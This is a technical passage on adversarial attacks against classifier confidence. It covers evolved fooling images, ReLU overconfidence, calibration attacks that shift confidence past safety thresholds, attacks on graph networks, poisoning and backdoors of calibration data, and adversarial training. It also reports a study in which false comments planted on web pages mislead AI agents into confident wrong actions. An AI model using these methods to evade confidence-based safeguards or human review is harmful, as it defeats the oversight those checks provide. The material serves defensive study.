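The ImageNet-O photographs described earlier show that a network without a "none of these" class can confidently misclassify ordinary pictures of things it wasn't trained to recognize. An attacker can also get the same result with an image made from scratch.

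In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images that a network misclassifies with high confidence. The algorithm starts from a set of random images, alters one at random and submits it to the network. If the new image gets a higher confidence for some class than any earlier image, the algorithm keeps it as the best image for that class and may use it to produce later ones. The algorithm uses only the network's confidences, so an attacker could run it without access to the weights.

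An evolutionary algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images for every digit that a handwritten-digit network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, was harder to fool with images that looked like static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. A second version of the algorithm generated images with regular patterns, such as symmetry and repetition, and reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

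The patterned images often contained some features of the class. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the algorithm only has to produce features that distinguish one class from the others, and that a network will classify an image by these features even when the rest of the object is missing. Confidence was lowest for cats and dogs. One explanation the researchers offer is that ImageNet has many similar breeds, so an image that scores highly for one breed tends to score highly for similar breeds too, and the softmax divides the probability among them.

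They also tried adding the fooling images to the training data as a class of their own. The retrained digit networks recognised the old fooling images, but the algorithm could always produce new ones that fooled them, even after many rounds of retraining. All these networks are more than ten years old, so the percentages are out of date, but it is still difficult to find training examples that cover everything outside the known classes.

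The structure of ReLU networks, a large family of networks, makes them highly confident far from their training data. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if almost any input $x$ is scaled up to $\alpha x$, the network's confidence tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

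The proof uses the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back to it. As $\alpha$ increases, $\alpha x$ therefore crosses a finite number of borders and then stays in one last region for good. There, the logit for class $k$ is

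$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

with fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. The gap between two logits grows in proportion to $\alpha$ unless their slopes $v_k \cdot x$ happen to be equal. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, in which case almost no direction produces a tie. The class with the steepest slope then leaves the others behind.

If the logit gap between two classes grows by 0.5 for each unit of $\alpha$, the confidence is 0.62 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 6$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 20$. Temperature scaling doesn't stop the confidence from approaching 1. If the logits are divided by 10, the confidence still reaches 0.95 at $\alpha = 60$. A confidence threshold doesn't help either, since the confidence eventually passes any threshold below 1.

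The softmax does not by itself cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax gives each class nearly the same probability. With 43 kinds of road sign, the confidence would be about 0.02.

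The theorem doesn't apply directly to camera images, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and so an image can't be scaled up without limit. For images, the relevant attack starts from an input of no known class and adjusts it within a budget to raise the largest class probability, whatever its label. Hein and colleagues did this to noise images with a budget of 0.3 per pixel. They could use such a large budget because noise has no original appearance to preserve.

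They also trained networks to return low confidence on noise, but these networks still gave high confidence to some images close to the noise images. To fix this, they used a method related to adversarial training, which trained the network on the highest-confidence image found near each noise image. Tests of unfamiliar inputs can miss this weakness, because a network may return low confidence on every noise image in a test set and still be easy to fool with an image right next to one of them.

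### Measurements on recent systems

Engineers who rely on a fallback generally expect a classifier to become less certain as its inputs get harder. Lu and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts such as "This is a photo of a dog", and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. They attacked one version of it on 16 image datasets with three methods, PGD among them, and allowed each pixel value to move by just 1/255. Average accuracy fell from 64% to below 6%. (The paper's tables disagree about the exact figure.)

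The study measured uncertainty as the entropy of the class probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. On most of the datasets, the attacks lowered both entropy and accuracy, so CLIP looked more certain on altered images than on the originals. This is probably because an ordinary photograph matches several of the texts to some degree, while an attack can make one wrong text match much better than the others.

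Entropy and confidence can rank predictions differently, though. With 1,000 classes, a probability of 0.6 on one class and an even spread over the rest gives an entropy of 3.4, while an even split between two classes gives a lower entropy of 0.7 but also a lower confidence of 0.5. The CLIP result is good evidence that attacks can remove the usual sign of difficulty, but it can't be converted into a share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.95.

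Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, measured how an attack affects the calibration of detectors that label images as real or AI-generated. The attacker could alter only a horizontal band covering 22% of the image's height, changing each pixel value by up to 16/255. The alteration also had to survive the resizing, compression and screenshots that images undergo online, so the attack maximises its average success over random versions of these operations. The detectors' expected calibration error rose from 0.167 on clean images to 0.251 with the band at the bottom and 0.237 with it at the top.

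The rise in ECE understates the attack's effect because ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. On clean images the detector was wrong only 3% of the time, and the overconfident part of an ECE can't exceed the error rate. So at least 0.137 of the clean ECE must have come from underconfidence, which is fairly harmless for a safety threshold. Budhkar and colleagues found that the detectors were systematically overconfident under attack.

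Some of the study's other figures are hard to reconcile. It reports that the detector took 78% of the altered fakes for real but was 88.5% accurate overall. With that error rate, accuracy on a balanced set of real and fake images could be at most 61%. A further analysis of what appears to be the same attack puts the share of fakes taken for real at 35.6%. The direction of the result seems sound, but its size is uncertain. The alterations were also digital. A physical alteration, such as a sticker on a road sign, would have to work from different distances and angles and in changing light, which is harder than surviving compression.

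The most direct evidence on thresholds comes from software agents that operate web pages. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four "decision models", which choose an action and return a confidence without writing out any reasoning first. They built 1,440 artificial pages, each with records, a comment from an outsider and two to four buttons, one of which was correct according to the records. The tasks were six kinds of calculation at eight levels of difficulty. The attacker could change only the comment, and used it either to assert a false conclusion or to misrepresent what the records meant.

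| Model | Clean pages | False conclusion | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8% right at 93.0% confidence | 36.8% at 83.4% | 36.6% at 76.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5% at 95.4% | 80.5% at 86.5% | 27.2% at 79.9% |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0% at 76.6% | 33.8% at 79.4% | 45.0% at 54.8% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6% at 90.4% | 43.0% at 89.3% | 40.4% at 79.0% |

All four models were well calibrated on clean pages, with an expected calibration error (ECE) below 4%. False evidence raised the ECE of TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.13 from 2.2% to 41.1%. Jev 1.14 largely withstood false conclusions, with an ECE of 6.9%, but false evidence raised its ECE to 52.8%. False evidence also led OpenAI's Luna Decisions to make mistakes, but it lowered the model's confidence, so a confidence threshold of 0.8 would have caught most of those mistakes.

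These attacks used no gradients and no access to the models' weights or confidences. Li and colleagues fixed the text of each comment before running any model. The attacker knew the task and its correct answer, as would most people who tamper with a page. A model can evidently be highly confident in a wrong answer even when nobody has optimised for it.

Good calibration on easy tasks did not protect Jev 1.13 from false evidence, which raised its ECE from 0.9% to 67.7% at the easiest level but only from 7.4% to 20.1% at the hardest. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's competence on easy tasks, where it calculates correctly from the false meaning and arrives confidently at the attacker's answer. False conclusions, by contrast, did more damage on hard tasks, where the model was less able to work out the answer in one step.

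Li and colleagues also applied confidence thresholds to Jev 1.13:

| Threshold | Pages | Answers accepted (of 1,440) | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Clean | 1,251 | 9 (0.7%) |
| 0.80 | False conclusion | 924 | 696 (75.3%) |
| 0.80 | False evidence | 700 | 586 (83.7%) |
| 0.95 | Clean | 1,091 | 2 (0.2%) |
| 0.95 | False conclusion | 484 | 464 (95.9%) |
| 0.95 | False evidence | 350 | 317 (90.6%) |

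Raising the confidence threshold makes the accepted answers more accurate on clean pages but less accurate on attacked ones. On pages with false evidence, raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 removes 71% of the right answers but only 46% of the wrong ones, so among answers above 0.80, the wrong ones tend to have higher confidence. Recalibration that only rescales the confidences can't fix this ordering.

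The stricter threshold still helps somewhat if attacks are rare. It cuts the number of confident mistakes on pages with false evidence from 586 to 317. If one page in a hundred carried false evidence and the rest were clean, the error rate among all accepted answers would be 1.19% at a threshold of 0.80 and 0.48% at 0.95. But attacked pages would account for 62% of the errors at 0.95.

In the same study, instructing Jev 1.13 to ignore outside information reduced its ECE under false evidence to 2.2%. This works only where the records alone are enough for the task, since an agent that has to summarise a discussion can't ignore the comments. With the same instruction, Luna Decisions' ECE under false conclusions fell only from 45.7% to 34.8%.

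The other change was to let a model reason briefly before answering. On 96 attacked pages, and with a prompt to treat outside claims cautiously, Luna Decisions chose correctly 38.5% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, which shares its base model but wrote about 28 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning on average, was right 95.8% of the time. Average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. The gain is large, but the sample was small, the pages were artificial, and nobody had adapted the comments to a model that reasons. The results also cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether the remaining mistakes would have stayed below a confidence threshold.

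## Attacks that change the confidence and leave the label alone

A calibration attack changes a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. Suppose a self-driving car reads road signs with a classifier and uses the classifier's confidence to decide which labels to act on. Under attack, every sign keeps the label it had, right or wrong, so accuracy stays the same, but the attack changes which labels the car acts on.

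If $\hat y(x)$ is the label the classifier gives to an image $x$ and $p_{\hat y}$ is its confidence in that label, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes

$$p_{\hat y}(x+\delta) \ \text{as large or as small as possible, with} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \hat y(x+\delta) = \hat y(x).$$

An attacker who wants a misclassification works within the same budget but tries to break the last condition.

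That condition limits the harm, because a calibration attack can push existing mistakes past the confidence threshold but can't create new ones. If a sign classifier is right on 97.2% of signs, confident misclassifications can't exceed 2.8% of its readings, however strong the attack. Ordinary attacks have no such limit and, as shown earlier, can usually pass the threshold too.

An attacker may still prefer a calibration attack because it needs a smaller change to the image, and some attackers only want to trigger the fallback. It also leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. Galil and El-Yaniv imagine a lender that grants loans when its model is confident that the applicant will repay. If the lender monitors only accuracy, it will notice a wave of misclassified applications but not distorted confidences. This advantage matters only where somebody eventually learns the right answers, which happens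 with loans but rarely with the road signs a car classifies.

### Reversing the order of right and wrong answers

The attack that Galil and El-Yaniv published in 2021 lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones. The attacker first compares the network's label with the true one. They then compute how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's confidence in its own label, and move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that suits them:

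$$\tilde x = \begin{cases} x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\, p_{\hat y}(x)\bigr) & \text{if the label is right,}\\ x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\, p_{\hat y}(x)\bigr) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker moves correctly classified images towards the decision boundary and misclassified images away from it. If a correctly classified image crosses the boundary, the attacker halves the step size $\epsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times in the published experiments. If every step tried crosses the boundary, the attacker leaves the image unchanged.

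In the two-class linear classifier from the previous section, the absolute values of the weights add up to 500, so a change of 0.005 per pixel can move the logit by 2.5.

| Reading | Confidence before | Change per pixel | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, logit 5 | 0.993 | 0.005 | 0.924 |
| Right, logit 2 | 0.881 | 0.0025 (after one halving) | 0.679 |
| Wrong, logit 1 in favour of the wrong label | 0.731 | 0.005 | 0.971 |

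With a threshold of 0.95, the car acts only on the first reading before the attack. After the attack, it acts on the third reading, which is the incorrect one.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They measured the damage with the risk-coverage curve, which plots the selective risk (the error rate among accepted answers) for every possible coverage. The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all coverages. If a network's confidences were random, the error rate would be about the same at every coverage, so the area would equal the overall error rate $e$. The worst possible ordering puts every wrong answer ahead of every right one. All accepted answers are then wrong until coverage reaches $e$, and beyond that the risk at coverage $c$ is $e/c$, which gives an area of

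$$\int_0^e 1\,dc + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{c}\,dc = e + e\ln\frac1e.$$

The table sets the measured areas between these two reference points. The last column applies the formula to each network's error rate.

| Network | Error rate (random ordering) | No attack | White-box, 0.0005 | White-box, 0.005 | Black-box, 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 43.7% | 58.2% |
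| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% | 18.5% | 55.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% | 23.7% | 63.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9% | 6.7% | 26.1% | 52.2% | 21.0% | 56.6% |
| VGG16 | 26.5% | 8.1% | 36.2% | 57.2% | 20.8% | 61.7% |

With white-box access and a change of 0.005 per pixel, the attack comes close to the worst ordering on every network. On EfficientNet-B0 it almost reaches it. Someone who asked that network for only its most confident 20% of answers would get almost nothing but mistakes. (The introduction to the paper puts this more mildly, as about 20% of the most confident predictions being wrong, but an area of 55.3% fits only the stronger version.)

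Even a change of 0.0005 makes the confidences worse than random, which matters if an attacker can feed numbers straight into the network. But an ordinary image file stores pixel values in steps of about 0.004, so rounding would normally erase a change that small. For an attacker who has to submit a file, the relevant results are those for 0.005, a little more than one step.

In the black-box version, the attacker gets only labels from the target network and computes the pixel changes on their own ten ResNet50 networks. The attack does the most damage when the target is also a ResNet50. On the other four networks, a change of 0.005 raises the average risk to about two and a half to three times its level without an attack, but the ordering is still better than random. At 0.05, or about 13 steps, the ordering is worse than random on all five networks.

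A network that has learned when to abstain is also vulnerable. SelectiveNet has an extra output, trained together with the rest, that scores how safe it is to accept each answer. One version for CIFAR-10 accepts 77.8% of the images and gets 0.67% of those wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv raised this error rate to 8.29% at the same coverage, using a white-box attack on the ordinary softmax confidence with a change of 0.005. The accepted mistakes then amounted to 6.45% of all images, and the network's overall error rate is 6.46%, so the system was accepting practically every mistake it made. Attacking the extra output instead raised the error rate among accepted images to 7.72%.

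These figures all describe a system that accepts a fixed share of its inputs. A car with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.95 instead sends right answers that fall below the threshold to the fallback, without accepting wrong answers in their place. The error rate among the signs it accepts can still rise close to 100%, but the number of wrong answers it acts on can't exceed the total number of signs it misclassifies.

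### Four forms of the attack

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, made a broader study of what an attacker can do to confidence under the same condition. They distinguish four forms. Two of them are basic and have an objective of their own. For a predicted label $k$, the underconfidence attack minimises the gap between the two largest probabilities, and the overconfidence attack minimises the distance of the largest from 1:

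$$p_k - \max_{j\ne k} p_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - p_k.$$

The other two forms decide image by image which of these to use.

| Form | What the attacker does | Needs the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | Lowers the confidence of every answer | No |
| Overconfidence | Raises the confidence of every answer | No |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lowers it for right answers, raises it for wrong ones | Yes |
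| Random confidence | Draws a target between $1/K$ and 1 at random for each image and moves the confidence towards it | No |

An attack that randomizes confidences does less damage in theory than one that maximizes miscalibration, but each random confidence looks more plausible on its own, and the confidences give no information about which answers are right.

The main experiments use a search that needs the network's confidences but not its weights. The attacker changes a randomly placed square of pixels, submits the result, and keeps the change only if the objective improves and the label stays the same. The search stops when the objective falls below 0.01 or after 1,000 attempts. Each pixel value can change by at most 0.05, more than the 8/255 (about 0.031) common in this field.

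There is a limit to how badly calibrated any attack can make a classifier with accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes. The $K$ probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least $1/K$, and every confidence lies between $1/K$ and 1. A right answer counts as 1, so its confidence can differ from its correctness by at most $1 - 1/K$. A wrong answer counts as 0 and can differ by at most 1. Averaging within bins can only make these gaps cancel, never grow, so the ECE is at most the average gap:

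$$\text{ECE} \le q\Bigl(1 - \frac1K\Bigr) + (1-q)\cdot 1 = 1 - \frac qK.$$

A maximum miscalibration attack tries to give every wrong answer a confidence of 1 and every right answer a confidence as close to $1/K$ as possible without changing its label, where $K$ is the number of classes. The upper limit on the resulting calibration error is 0.977 for a classifier that recognizes 43 kinds of sign with 97.2% accuracy, but only 0.5 for a two-class detector that is always right.

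Obadinma and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 networks on 500 test images from each dataset and averaged the results over three training runs. The datasets include a German collection of sign images in 43 classes and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Attack | Signs: ECE | Signs: average confidence | Signs: average queries | CIFAR-100: ECE | CIFAR-100: average confidence | CIFAR-100: average queries |
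|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.980 | – | 0.052 | 0.916 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.396 | 0.591 | 198 | 0.540 | 0.465 | 74 |
| Overconfidence | 0.029 | 0.998 | 12 | 0.124 | 0.996 | 16 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.419 | 0.597 | 142 | 0.606 | 0.502 | 73 |
| Random confidence | 0.399 | 0.599 | 139 | 0.558 | 0.514 | 69 |

An attacker who can see the classifier's confidences needs an average of about 142 queries per sign to raise the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.019 to 0.419. Accuracy stayed at 97.2% on signs and 88.1% on CIFAR-100 throughout.

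The result is still well below the limit of 0.977. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the cap on the number of attempts. The objective for right answers probably contributes too, because it is already zero when two classes have a probability of 0.5 each, so it doesn't push the confidence further down towards 1/43.

Attackers with white-box access did less damage in these experiments than the random search did. Their attack used projected gradient descent with ten steps per image, and it raised the ECE to 0.226 on signs and 0.187 on CIFAR-100. Gradient steps that change the confidence a lot also tend to flip the label, so the researchers had to discard most of each update when lowering confidence. These white-box figures don't measure the worst case, since an attacker who knows the weights can run the random search instead.

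Lowering a classifier's confidence takes fewer queries than raising it. Obadinma and colleagues started with signs that the network classified with about 90% confidence. On average, they needed 12 queries to lower the confidence by ten percentage points and 99 to raise it as far as they could. The softmax explains part of this difference. With two classes, lowering the confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 means reducing the logit from 2.2 to 1.4, while raising it to 0.99 means increasing the logit to 4.6. But an attacker who only wants to pass a threshold of 0.95 can stop at a logit of 2.9, which is no larger a change than the one needed to reach 0.80.

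Larger networks were no safer on CIFAR-100. The maximum miscalibration attack produced an ECE of 0.531 on ResNet-18, 0.606 on ResNet-50 and 0.539 on ResNet-152, although it used more queries on larger networks.

An attacker who can't query the target can prepare the images on another network. Images altered to make a Vision Transformer underconfident also lowered the average confidence of a ResNet-50, from 0.916 to 0.780 with the random search and to 0.729 with the gradient version. The attacker can check the labels only on their own network, so some labels may change on the target.

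### Why ECE can miss the dangerous direction

The overconfidence attack on the sign classifier is potentially the most harmful of the four for a system with a confidence threshold, even though it raised ECE only from 0.019 to 0.029.

If a classifier reports 100% confidence on every input, all its answers fall into one bin with an average confidence of 1 and an accuracy of $q$. Its ECE is then $1-q$, which is its error rate. For the sign classifier this would be 0.028, which would pass as good calibration in most papers, even though no confidence threshold would reject any of its answers.

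The table works this through for 1,000 signs, of which a classifier reads 972 correctly and 28 wrongly. The confidences are invented.

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | Accepted at 0.95 | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers 1.00, wrong answers 0.60 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 972 | 0 |
| All answers 1.00 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 1,000 | 28 |
| All answers 0.60 | 0.372 | 0.166 | 0 | 0 |

All the protection that the threshold gave in the first row is gone in the second, and the ECE is 0.011 higher. The third row has no confident mistakes, but its ECE is more than ten times that of the second. The Brier score ranks the three rows in the same order as the ECE.

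As noted earlier, overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, but underconfidence can add almost as much as the accuracy. The gap between these two limits widens as a classifier becomes more accurate. The sign classifier makes mistakes on only 2.8% of signs, so at least 0.391 of its ECE of 0.419 under maximum miscalibration must come from underconfidence. That ECE therefore mostly measures how often the car would slow down for no reason.

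An attack can improve ECE. The overconfidence attack lowered it in four of the six combinations of network and dataset in the main experiments. The Vision Transformer for signs was somewhat underconfident before the attack, with 94.7% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.922. The attack raised its average confidence to 0.976 and reduced its ECE from 0.040 to 0.029, so an engineer who monitored only ECE would have concluded that the classifier had improved.

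The average confidence also doesn't show how confident the classifier was in its mistakes, because they are too small a share of its predictions to affect the average much. After the overconfidence attack, the ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.998 on signs. Its mistakes may have been highly confident too, but if every right answer had a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer 0.93, the average would still be 0.998, and a threshold of 0.95 would catch every mistake. With 500 test images, there are also only about 14 mistakes in each run.

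Obadinma and colleagues also report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov error, which doesn't use bins. It is the largest gap between the running totals of confidence and correctness when answers are sorted by confidence. It rose only from 0.008 to 0.029 under the overconfidence attack on signs, so it has the same weakness. Neither measure gives the share of wrong answers above the threshold in use, which is what matters for a safety mechanism. Galil and El-Yaniv's risk-coverage curves come closer because they show the error rate among accepted answers.

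### What the attacker has to know

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack and the maximum miscalibration attack both require the true label of every image, because the attacker has to know whether to raise or lower the confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv call this a weakness for large-scale attacks. Distorting a million confidences would require a million correct labels, and if the attacker had an easy way to get them, the defender could probably use it too.

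An attacker can use another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels. This works less well the more mistakes the two models share. Suppose the car's classifier misreads 28 signs in 1,000 and the attacker's model misreads 14 of those in the same way. The attacker will treat those 14 readings as correct and lower their confidence, which makes the threshold more likely to catch them. Some overlap is likely because images that are hard for one network tend to be hard for every network.

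The need for labels is a much smaller obstacle to an attacker who targets a few inputs. For example, someone who tampers with a stop sign already knows its correct label.

Underconfidence, overconfidence and random confidence attacks use only the label that the network predicts. If the classifier is accurate, knowing the true label adds very little to the ECE an attacker can cause. On signs, the maximum miscalibration attack, which uses the true label, reached an ECE of 0.419, while lowering every confidence reached 0.396. Knowing the true label matters more to an attacker who wants the system to accept a wrong answer and send correct ones to the fallback.

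An attacker may also ignore whether the answers are right. In Galil and El-Yaniv's lending example, someone who wants to bankrupt the company can raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every rejection. The company will then lend to people it would otherwise have turned down or examined more closely.

### Attacks on availability

An underconfidence attack makes a system stop acting on correct answers. If the fallback is safe, nobody gets hurt, but the system becomes less useful. Security engineers call this a loss of availability.

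In the sign experiment, the average confidence under the underconfidence attack was 0.591, and no confidence can be below 1/43. If a share $s$ of the readings were still at 0.95 or more, the average would be at least $0.95s + (1-s)/43$, so $s$ can't exceed about 61%. A car with a threshold of 0.95 would therefore use its fallback on at least about 39% of the attacked signs, although it classifies 97.2% of them correctly. The true share is probably higher, since this bound assumes the distribution of confidences most favourable to the car.

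An attacker usually controls only some of the inputs, so the overall fallback rate rises only modestly. If the system accepts a fraction $a$ of clean inputs and the attacker can force the fallback on a share $\alpha$ of all inputs, the overall rate is $1 - a(1-\alpha)$. With $a = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, it rises from 10% to 10.9%. To double the original 10%, the attacker would have to supply about 11% of the inputs, which is plausible for a website where anyone can upload pictures but much less so for a hospital's scanner. By contrast, a very small share of attacked inputs can double the rate of confident mistakes.

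But an attacker can choose where the effect occurs, as with confident mistakes. If someone alters the signs at one junction, every car of that model may slow down there.

Many systems send low-confidence cases to a person, whose time is limited. Obadinma and colleagues point out that an underconfidence attack would send experts more cases and slow down their decisions. If this goes on for long, the operators may lower the confidence threshold to reduce the load. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.80 lets through mistakes that would have gone to review, so an attack on availability can also make the system accept more errors, even if the attacker never raises a confidence score.

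The fallback may also be less safe than acting. Suppose a system blocks a bank transfer only if a classifier labels it "fraud" with at least 95% confidence. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraudster who lowers the confidence of such a label from 99% to 60%. The label is still correct, but the system no longer blocks the transfer automatically. If transfers go through until somebody reviews them, lowering the confidence helps the fraudster as much as changing the label would.

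An operator can detect an underconfidence attack from the drop in average confidence or the jump in fallbacks, without knowing any true labels. The attack leaves accuracy unchanged, but on signs it lowered average confidence from 0.980 to 0.591. The overconfidence attack raised the average only from 0.980 to 0.998 and would make fallbacks rarer, which few operators would think to investigate.

### Networks that classify accounts and papers by their connections

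A graph neural network classifies items by their features and their connections to other items. A bank might use one to label accounts as honest or fraudulent, with the accounts as nodes and the transactions between them as edges. An attacker who can't change a customer's age or history can still add edges by making transactions.

Dang and colleagues adapted the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks to such networks. Their attacker has white-box access but can add or remove only a limited number of edges, all of which must touch the target node, such as a fraudster's own account.

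Preserving the label is harder when an attacker changes the edges of a graph than when they change the pixels of an image. The attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can only add or remove an edge, and one such change can flip the label. When Dang and colleagues combined the original underconfidence objective with an existing method that picks edges by their gradient, the attack succeeded on only 76 of 100 targets. It tended to fail on nodes where the two leading classes were already close.

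They made several changes. The first replaces the gap between the two largest probabilities with the distance of the whole distribution from an even spread over all $C$ classes:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{1/C}.$$

With four classes and probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the top two probabilities are equal, so the old objective cannot be improved further. The new objective is still 0.69 at that point and falls to zero only when every class has a probability of 0.25.

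Before choosing an edge, the method also predicts how much changing it would narrow the current label's lead, and ranks edges lower if they seem likely to flip the label. If the label flips anyway, the objective switches to restoring the original one. At each step, the method keeps several promising altered graphs instead of only the best, so that one bad choice doesn't end the search.

With these changes, the attack succeeded on all 100 targets and lowered the confidence by 0.364 on average, compared with 0.285 for the simpler method. Flipping edges at random also succeeded on all 100 and lowered the confidence by 0.237, nearly two thirds as much. An attacker with no knowledge of the network could therefore lower the confidence substantially just by making random transactions.

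On PubMed, a citation network of scientific papers, the full attack raised the ECE from 0.055 to 0.135 for a classifier recalibrated with temperature scaling. On Cora, another citation network, it rose from 0.045 to 0.089. These values are much smaller than those for images, but the two may not be comparable. In their proofs, Dang and colleagues define ECE by averaging over the classes, which gives lower values than the usual definition, and their experiments may do the same.

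The overconfidence attack again had an uneven effect on ECE. Dang and colleagues tested it on four datasets with five recalibration methods each, and ECE fell in 6 of the 20 cases. As with images, we can infer little from these ECE changes about whether the mistakes became more confident.

### Confidence that a language model states in words

A language model can state its confidence alongside its answer, for example "I am 90% sure". Calibration attacks can be defined the same way here, as attacks that change the stated figure but not the answer.

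An attack on stated confidence would probably look different from one on softmax confidence. A softmax confidence is a smooth function of the pixels, so the attacker can follow its gradient. A stated confidence is text that the model generates from its whole input, and someone who can add text to that input may be able to shift the confidence with a plain sentence, such as a claim that experts are certain of the answer or that they disagree about it. Keeping the answer fixed is harder, because the model produces both the answer and the confidence from the same altered input. The false comments that Li and colleagues placed on web pages, described earlier, often changed the answers along with the confidences, so they were not calibration attacks in this sense. A test of stated confidence has to record how often the answer changed, so that damage to the answers can be separated from damage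 to the confidences.

### Tampering with training and calibration data

An attacker can also alter the classifier's training data, which is called poisoning. Obadinma and colleagues describe a poisoning attack, published by Zeng and colleagues in 2023, that creates a region of high confidence around chosen inputs from outside the domain of the training data. The network's confidence on these inputs should be low. According to Dang and colleagues, the attack sharply reduces the entropy of the network's predictions but preserves its accuracy on ordinary data, which makes the attack hard to detect.

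High confidence on an input that belongs to no class is worse for a confidence threshold than distorted confidence on a familiar image. Any answer about such an input is wrong, so the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't limit how many wrong answers can pass the threshold. The attacker also doesn't need to alter the input at test time.

To create a backdoor, the attacker would train the network to become highly confident only when the image contains a particular pattern, such as a small sticker. Its confidences would be normal on images without the pattern, so calibration tests on ordinary data would show nothing wrong.

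The labelled data that engineers use to calibrate a classifier after training is a smaller target than the training set and may be less well guarded. Temperature scaling fits its constant, the temperature, to this data, and changing the temperature never changes the predicted label. Suppose a misread sign has logits of 2, 1 and 0. With a temperature of 1 the confidence is 0.665, and with a temperature of one third it is 0.950, enough to pass the threshold. An attacker who could lower the temperature that far would carry out an overconfidence attack on every input at once.

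An attacker would have to add many examples to the calibration set to raise a classifier's confidence substantially through temperature scaling. For example, a two-class classifier might give every calibration example a logit of 2, and so a confidence of 0.88, and be right 88% of the time. Its correct temperature is 1. If the attacker adds examples with the same logit that the classifier always gets right, the classifier looks underconfident and the fitted temperature falls. But if the added examples make up 10% of the set, the temperature falls only to 0.94. They would have to make up 58% of the set to raise the confidence to 0.95.

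Choosing a threshold from labelled data is more fragile, because the choice depends on a small number of errors. The procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv, described earlier, used about 5,000 images and a target error rate of 1%, and it accepted 78.6% of fresh images. At that coverage, it allows at most about 39 errors among the accepted calibration images. If an attacker changed the labels of 50 confidently misclassified images, 1% of the total, to match the network's answers, the procedure would count 50 errors too few. It would then choose a lower threshold with a true error rate of roughly 2%.

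## What adversarial training does to calibration

Adversarial training is the best-known defence against altered inputs. It alters each training image to raise the network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. This makes the network harder to fool but also tends to make it less confident, even on unaltered images. Its confidence becomes more trustworthy on some inputs but not others, and published studies use different inputs.

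### The min-max objective

Ordinary training searches for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} J(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Bigr]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, usually a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples it produces.

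A small example shows why this lowers confidence. Suppose a car distinguishes "stop" from "50 km/h" by a single score, which is positive when the reading is right. 70% of the signs are clear and score 3, and 30% are faint and score 1. An attacker can lower any score by 2, so clear signs drop to 1 and faint signs drop to −1, which is a misreading. For simplicity, suppose training chooses only a factor $s$ that multiplies the score to give the logit.

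The classifier reads every unaltered sign correctly, so ordinary training can always reduce the loss by increasing $s$, and the confidence approaches 1. In adversarial training, the logit is $s$ on 70% of the signs and $-s$ on the other 30%. The average loss is

$$0.7\log(1+e^{-s}) + 0.3\log(1+e^{s}),$$

which is smallest when $1/(1+e^{-s}) = 0.7$, or $s \approx 0.85$.

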